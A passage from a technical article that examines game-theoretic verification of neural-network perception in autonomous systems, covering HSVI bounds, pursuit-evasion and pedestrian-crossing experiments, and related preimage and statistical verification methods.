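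The upper bound comes from a list of beliefs $b_i$ with known upper values $y_i$. Convexity allows the algorithm to interpolate between them. The three-cell game has values of 30 at equal odds and 45 when the pursuer is sure, so a belief of 0.75, halfway between, is worth at most 37.5. When no mixture of stored beliefs matches the new one exactly, the bound includes a penalty:

$$V_{ub}(s_1,b)=\min_{\lambda}\;\sum_i\lambda_iy_i+\tfrac12(U-L)\int\Big|b-\sum_i\lambda_ib_i\Big|,$$

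where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest conceivable scores. With particle beliefs, this penalty is severe. Two single points differ completely even if they are a millimetre apart, so a stored value at one gives no useful upper bound at the other. The alpha-functions, by contrast, give lower bounds for whole regions.

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

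1. **Start with trivial bounds.** The worst score is 0. The best would be a capture at every step for ever, and with a discount factor of 0.7 this is worth 100 + 70 + 49 + … = 100/0.3 = 333.33.
2. **Solve the game at the current belief.** One linear program uses the lower bound as the value of the future and another uses the upper bound. Their solutions, with those of the dual programs, give strategies for both players.
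3. **Update both bounds.** The lower bound gains one alpha-function, computed region by region as in the parking case, and the upper bound gains one belief with its value.
4. **Choose the next belief.** For each move the pursuer might make and each percept it might receive, the algorithm computes how far the gap between the bounds exceeds a tolerance. It multiplies this excess by the probability of the move and percept, and goes to the belief with the largest result. For these probabilities, it takes the pursuer's strategy from the upper bound and the evader's from the lower bound, so each player is optimistic.
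5. **Turn back and repeat.** When no next belief has a positive excess, the algorithm returns along the same path, updating each belief again. It starts another pass if the gap at the initial belief is still larger than the target $\varepsilon$.

The tolerance grows with depth because later errors count for less. Apart from a small correction, it is $\varepsilon/\beta^t$ after $t$ steps. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\beta=0.7$, it is about 2 after two steps and 35 after ten. After 17 steps it exceeds 333.33, the largest possible gap, so every pass must end.

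The correction accounts for the opponent's effect on beliefs. In a POMDP, the next belief depends only on the agent's action and observation, but in a game the evader can alter its strategy slightly and produce a belief very close to one the algorithm has already settled. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček therefore made the tolerance slightly stricter, so that settling one belief also settles its neighbours. In a finite game, only finitely many beliefs can be chosen so that no two are neighbours, so their algorithm must stop.

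Yan and colleagues needed a different argument for continuous states but proved the same kind of guarantee. For any starting belief and any $\varepsilon>0$, the algorithm terminates with bounds at most $\varepsilon$ apart and the true value between them. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. If the user stops the algorithm early, the bounds are still correct but may be far apart.

### How far the bounds closed

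In the experiments, most runs ended at a two-hour limit.

| Pursuers | Network | Starting points | Discount factor | Minutes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | finer | 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| 1 | finer | 1 | 0.7 | 120 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| 1 | finer | 2 | 0.7 | 120 | 4.53 | 11.57 |
| 1 | finer | 1 | 0.8 | 120 | 9.88 | 16.29 |
| 1 | finer | 1 | 0.9 | 120 | 22.39 | 58.91 |
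| 1 | coarser | 1 | 0.99 | 3 | 34.97 | 35.97 |
| 2 | finer | 1 | 0.7 | 120 | 14.13 | 39.94 |

A score between 5.28 and 6.63 is low. A single certain capture eight steps into the game would be worth 5.76. As in the aircraft case, the score can't be read directly as a probability because of discounting.

Two pursuers do much better than one. Their lower bound of 14.13 is above the single pursuer's upper bound of 6.63, even though each can move in only four directions. It is unclear exactly how much the second pursuer adds, because the pair's upper bound is almost three times its lower bound.

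The single-pursuer run made most of its progress early, completing 169 iterations in the first 15 minutes and only 95 in the next 105. During those 105 minutes the number of alpha-functions rose from 184 to 515, and all of them enter the linear programs. In Yan and colleagues' formulation, the lower-bound program has a variable for each combination of pursuer action, percept and alpha-function. With eight actions and nine percepts, that makes 13,248 such variables after 15 minutes and 37,080 after two hours. The operations on polyhedra also take a lot of computation, and random strategies create many branches to explore. With two pursuers, each state has 64 joint actions instead of 32, and there are 81 possible pairs of percepts.

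Slow progress is normal for this kind of game. Horák and colleagues optimised their finite-state solver in several ways and still allowed it ten hours.

But the runs from one starting point are smaller problems than the continuous setting suggests. With moves of one unit in a 3×3 square, each player can reach only nine positions from a typical starting point, so there are at most 81 combinations of positions for the two players. The difficulty lies mainly in the strategies and beliefs. The experiments show that the method can handle a learned partition within a game, but they barely test how well it works when play can reach many different points.

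### A coarser network

Yan and colleagues trained two networks for the pursuer, each with one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons. The preimages consist of 48 polytopes (bounded polyhedra) for the finer network and 50 for the coarser one. The coarser network's borders follow the intended grid badly.

In one simulation with the coarser network, the pursuer starts in the central cell, but the network places it in a corner. A step later, the pursuer is in an edge cell and the network places it in the adjacent corner. To keep the pursuer inside the area, the model restricts its moves according to the cell the network reports. If that cell is the bottom-left corner, for example, the pursuer may not move left or down. The network's errors therefore rule out useful moves and leave parts of the area unvisited. The evader goes to one of two opposite corners and stays there.

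The pursuer's strategy already takes these errors into account. In a run that begins at a single known point, the pursuer could work out its exact position by adding up its own moves. The misreadings still put it at a disadvantage because they restrict which moves it may make. The simulation is therefore good evidence that an informed opponent can exploit poor perception, but part of the effect comes from a modelling choice about which moves are legal.

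Yan and colleagues call the pursuer's performance considerably worse with the coarser network. The size of the difference is unclear from the table, because no two rows compare the networks at the same discount factor. Rewards are never negative, so lowering the discount factor cannot raise the value. At a factor of 0.9, the coarser network's value is therefore at most 35.97, while the finer network's is between 22.39 and 58.91. These ranges overlap, so this indirect comparison is inconclusive too. The game was easier to solve with the coarser network because fewer regions were reachable, and that run was the only one to finish before its time limit, with a gap just below 1.

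### Computing moves during play

HSVI produces bounds, which a player still needs to turn into moves. Re-solving the game at each new belief is not safe, because the belief depends on a possibly false assumption about the opponent.

In the three-cell game, suppose the pursuer's earlier plan guaranteed 30 wherever the evader might be, and its updated belief now puts the evader at the left end with probability 0.75. Under the best strategy for that belief, the pursuer searches only the left and middle cells. If the evader has played differently from what the pursuer assumed and is at the right end, the pursuer gets nothing.

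*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a constraint taken from Horák and colleagues. The pursuer keeps an alpha-function as well as a belief. At every move it solves one linear program, which requires the new strategy's value to be at least the alpha-function's value in each state the pursuer considers possible. In the example, this forces the pursuer to search all three cells equally. The solution also supplies the alpha-function for the next move.

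The guarantee requires the pursuer's belief to include the true state, though its probabilities can be wrong. Yan and colleagues ensure this by having the pursuer assume that the evader is equally likely to choose any of its actions. In Horák and colleagues' version, the belief could miss the true state and even become empty. But Yan and colleagues' cautious assumption can leave the belief with many states, which makes the linear programs larger.

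The evader also solves one linear program per move, using the upper bound. Its strategy depends on what the pursuer believes, so it keeps an estimate of that belief, called the inferred belief, and updates it from the pursuer's moves and percepts. The inferred belief can differ from the pursuer's actual belief because the pursuer assumes the evader plays uniformly at random, while the estimate uses the evader's actual strategy. In one recorded position, the pursuer's belief included a state that was missing from the inferred belief.

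This mismatch does not weaken the guarantee. Yan and colleagues prove that from the initial belief, which both players know, the pursuer's strategy achieves at least the value minus $\varepsilon$ against any evader, and the evader's strategy holds any pursuer to at most the value plus $\varepsilon$. However, the evader may not fully exploit a pursuer who makes mistakes.

The online method depends on HSVI closing the gap between its bounds beforehand. In the test, again with a discount factor of 0.7, HSVI computed bounds of 5.07 and 6.07 with a two-hour time limit. The resulting strategies gave the pursuer a positive probability of eventually catching the evader. Yan and colleagues show snapshots of play but report no average scores or times per move, so the evidence for efficiency is mainly the small number of linear programs.

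In this game the evader can exploit the network's errors but cannot cause them, because the network's only input is the pursuer's position. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study an adversary that attacks perception directly. It knows the true state and chooses what the agent observes, within a set of permitted distortions. They split each step in two, so that the adversary picks the observation before the agent acts. This gives a finite one-sided game, which they solve with a modified version of Horák and colleagues' algorithm. Their tests include the Atari game Freeway, with the solver looking 12 steps ahead. They also prove that in some of these games no single strategy is optimal for every starting distribution, even if the agent remembers all its observations. They therefore compute a strategy for one given starting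 distribution.

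## The pedestrian crossing: what is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

A car approaching a crossing has to choose its speed before it knows whether a pedestrian at the side of the road will step out. Yan and colleagues use this as their other test case for the one-sided game. It is the closest of their cases to real use, because the network was trained on video of real streets from PIE, a public dataset for predicting whether pedestrians intend to cross.

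The network is a ReLU classifier with four inputs: the pedestrian's position relative to the car one step ago, $(x_1,y_1)$, and now, $(x_2,y_2)$, where $x$ is the distance to the side and $y$ the distance ahead, in metres. It classifies the pedestrian as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The preimages of the three labels have irregular borders, but some of their features make sense. A pedestrian who stands still or moves away from the road is generally classified as unlikely to cross, and the network's predictions are cautious if the first observation comes from far away.

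The car knows only its own speed, which is at most 30 km/h, and the latest label. In each step it brakes or accelerates at 3 m/s², or keeps its speed. The pedestrian sees everything and either moves across or turns back, since the model has no option to stand still. If the car has speed $v_1$ and acceleration $a_1$, the pedestrian has speed $v_2$ and the step lasts $\Delta t$, the new position is

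$$x_2'=x_2\pm v_2\,\Delta t,\qquad y_2'=y_2-v_1\,\Delta t-\tfrac12 a_1\,\Delta t^2.$$

Nothing in these equations is random. Chance enters only through the players' strategies and the car's initial belief about where the pedestrian is.

A crash occurs when $x_2\le 0.5$ and $y_2\le 2.5$, which puts the box around the pedestrian within half a metre to the side of the car and one metre ahead of it. The car receives a penalty of 200 for each step in this region.

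The car has little room to delay braking. At 3 m/s², it needs 11.6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 7.4 metres from 24 km/h. The model covers pedestrians up to 10 metres ahead, and the car must stop at least 2.5 metres short of them, so it has at most 7.5 metres. Above about 24 km/h, it is not guaranteed to stop in time. Real cars can brake more than twice as hard in an emergency, so the model is pessimistic in this respect.

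The pedestrian's stated speed of 4.5 m/s looks wrong, because it is a running speed. A step lasts about 0.3 seconds, so the pedestrian covers at least 1.25 metres in each. The crash region is only half a metre wide, and the model checks for a crash only between steps, so a pedestrian could run through the region without the model registering a crash. At 4.5 km/h, a normal walking pace, the pedestrian would cover under 0.4 metres per step, which is too little to cross the region between checks. The units may be mixed up, since the paper gives the car's speeds in km/h in one place and in m/s in another.

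### What the simulations show

In their simulations, Yan and colleagues fixed the pedestrian's behaviour to simply crossing the road, while the car followed its computed strategy. They report finding safe strategies in many cases. In one example, the network recognises early that the pedestrian will cross, and the car avoids a crash. They also show two runs of one strategy from a starting point where the network recognises this much later. The second run shows that the strategy is not always safe, and they could not find an always-safe strategy from that starting point.

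This failure is informative because the pedestrian caused it just by walking straight across, without exploiting the car's mistakes. However, it does not prove that no safe strategy exists. A proof would need an upper bound below the score for never crashing, and none of the published runs has one. The successes are even weaker evidence, since a safe run against one fixed pedestrian does little to show that the car would be safe against others. The paper does not report how many simulations ended in a crash.

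### What the bounds guarantee

In principle, the bounds cover every pedestrian the model allows, but they need some interpretation. The paper defines the reward as −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so no score could be positive. Yet the published scores run from 0 to 666.67 at a discount factor of 0.7, and from 0 to 1,000 at 0.8. These ranges fit a reward of 200 for every step without a crash and 0 for every step with one, because 200/0.3 = 666.67 and 200/0.2 = 1,000. Adding 200 to the reward at every step does not change which strategies are best. The calculations below assume this version of the reward and are not in the paper.

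All three runs in the table stopped at the two-hour limit.

| Discount factor | Starting points | Alpha-functions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Last step by which a certain crash is impossible |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1,928 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 46.13 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2,783 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 140.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2,089 | 805.92 | 1,000.00 | 194.08 | 0 |

The lower bound of 620.54 in the first row is 93% of the maximum score, 666.67, but this does not mean a 93% chance of safety. A strategy with that score could crash every time at step 5, about a second and a half after the start. With a discount factor of 0.7, a crash that lasts one step lowers the score by 200 × 0.7⁴ = 48.0 at step 4 and by 200 × 0.7⁵ = 33.6 at step 5. The bound is 46.13 below the maximum, which rules out a certain crash by step 4 but not one at step 5.

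More generally, if $G$ is the gap between the lower bound and the score for never crashing, then

$$P(\text{crash by step }T)\;\le\;\frac{G}{200\,\beta^{T}}.$$

In the first row, this limits the probability of a crash to at most 47% by step 2 and 96% by step 4, and gives no limit after that. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% over ten steps (about three seconds) would require a gap of 0.056, about 1/800 of its current size. In the other two rows, the formula gives no limit beyond the starting position.

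The true risk may be much lower. The upper bounds stayed at their initial values, and Yan and colleagues explain that they chose starting beliefs from which a car driving optimally should be able to avoid a crash. If they are right, the true value is the maximum, and the gap between the bounds is due entirely to unfinished computation.

The size of the gaps fits this explanation. The lower bound starts at 0, the score for crashing at every step. If the algorithm had established safety for the first $n$ steps and the bound still counted a crash at every later step, the gap would be $\beta^n$ times the maximum. The gaps correspond to $n$ of about 7.5 and 7.3 in the two runs from one starting point, and 4.4 in the run from two points. So the algorithm may have established safety for roughly the first two seconds in the one-point runs and little more than one second in the other. A small probability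 of an early crash could produce the same gaps, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A direct bound on the probability of a crash within ten steps would be much easier to use, because an engineer could compare it with a safety requirement. The undecidability that led the group to use discounting is a problem only when the game has no time limit. From one or two known starting points, a ten-step game is finite, with at most 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of joint actions from each point. Solving it could still take a lot of computation.

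### From coordinates to images

The classifier in the model receives the pedestrian's exact position. In a real car, a vision system first has to find the pedestrian in a camera image, and it may misplace the bounding box or miss the pedestrian. The analysis accounts for every mistake the classifier makes about the pedestrian's intention, but it does not cover errors in locating the pedestrian.

Including the vision system would require the preimages of a far larger network. In her talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) notes that the computation needed for an exact preimage can double with every unstable neuron, one that is on for some inputs and off for others. Her more recent work therefore approximates preimages. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers,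 including one whose first layer alone has 28,800 activations.

Their method first computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output over a region of inputs. The inputs whose lower bound is high enough to ensure the label form a polytope that certainly lies within the preimage. If this polytope leaves too much of the preimage uncovered, the algorithm picks an unstable neuron, splits the region according to whether that neuron is on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each part. The result is valid whenever the user stops the algorithm. The upper bounds give an outer approximation in the same way.

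Björklund and colleagues tested the method on 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, in which a patch of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels could take any colours. The aim was to cover 90% of the patches that leave the network's answer unchanged. For a convolutional network, the method reached this target within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the previous method. For a network from the VCAS aircraft system, it covered 96% of a preimage in 0.8 seconds. The polytopes are guaranteed to be correct, but the percentages are estimates from random samples.

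In a game, approximating leaves the label uncertain for inputs between the inner and outer approximations. An algorithm could let the opponent choose the label for those inputs, which would keep the lower bound valid but make it more pessimistic. Björklund and colleagues do not apply their method to games. Their traffic-sign tests also vary only a small patch of one image at a time, while a moving car would need labels for every image it might see.

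Another option is to design the network so that its preimages are simple. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) describes a predictor whose preimages are exactly finite unions of ellipsoids, and proves that such predictors can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set. Engineers would have to replace existing networks, and the new ones may need to be very large, because the proven error for $Q$ components and $d$ inputs shrinks like $Q^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many components with four inputs and about a million times as many with twenty. The group's game algorithms would also need changes, because the intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid.

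### Measuring how often perception fails

Even a perfect preimage would identify only the images that the network labels "unlikely". Nobody has an exact formula for which images a pedestrian eight metres away produces, because they depend on light, clothing and weather. Several groups therefore treat the camera and network together as a black box and measure its errors.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) apply this to a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images. They divide positions and speeds into a grid, count how often each size of error occurs in each cell, and turn the counts into confidence intervals. The result is an MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities, which PRISM can check. The guarantee is that, with a chosen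 confidence in the data, a run is safe with at least a computed probability.

They also check whether the intervals still fit when the car moves to a new environment. For each cell, they use new data to compute the probability that the true error rates lie within the old intervals. For the whole system, they report the median over the cells, because cells with little data would make the minimum uselessly low. Up to half the cells may therefore have a lower probability than the one reported, and a dangerous situation could be among them.

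*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environment condition and checks the resulting Markov chain in PRISM. Both methods analyse a finished controller, whereas solving the games produces a strategy.

Unlike the pedestrian game, these methods use real images and give probabilities of actual events, but they don't model an opponent. A network with an average error rate of 1% over the recorded data could still be wrong every time for a pedestrian who takes one particular path to the road. The exact method finds such paths because it uses the locations of the borders. Peper and colleagues also sample the environment's influence anew at each step, which could underestimate lasting problems such as a dirty lens.

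In the talk, Kwiatkowska describes a statistical method for a robot that moves through a crowd of pedestrians and predicts where they will go. Adaptive conformal prediction uses the predictor's recent errors to set a margin around its forecasts, and a safety shield then restricts the robot's actions during planning. The method can aim for any chosen probability of safety, and Kwiatkowska reports better results than earlier methods on real data. The margin is based on how people have moved, so it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately behaves differently.

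All these approaches could also use more of the network's output. The game's classifier passes on only its top label. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, keep the confidence scores. Their simulated robot arm takes a closer look when its confidence in how objects are arranged is low. It completed 88% to 94% of stacking tasks, in 50 trials of each of three task types. These success rates were measured without an opponent and are not worst-case guarantees.

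### Uncertain movement and slow computation

The game also assumes that the equations of motion are exactly right. He and Parker relax a similar assumption with their probability intervals, but only for finite games, the largest with over two million states. Parker shows in his tutorial how to get such intervals from data. After $N$ observations of an action in a given state, the estimated probability of each outcome is accurate to within

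$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

with confidence $1-\gamma$. A thousand observations and 99% confidence give a margin of about 0.05.

This would not help the pedestrian model as it stands, because every move has a single outcome with probability 1, so there is nothing to widen. He and Parker require the modeller to know which outcomes are possible, and vary only how likely they are. A wet road changes where the car ends up, so the modeller would first have to add weaker braking as a separate outcome. Their method would still lack the continuous state space and the neural network.

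The method's simplest limitation is that it is slow. Yan and colleagues present it as a baseline for measuring faster methods, because it follows the network's true decision borders. They plan to merge neighbouring polyhedra and to try Monte Carlo planning, which samples possible futures. In her 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska still lists scaling to complex networks among the major open challenges.

They also want to study games in which neither player sees everything, starting with restricted cases such as games with public observations. Real pedestrians cannot see a car's exact speed or its network's output about them. A model that included these limits could justify less cautious driving, but its guarantee would no longer cover a pedestrian who knew more than the model assumed.
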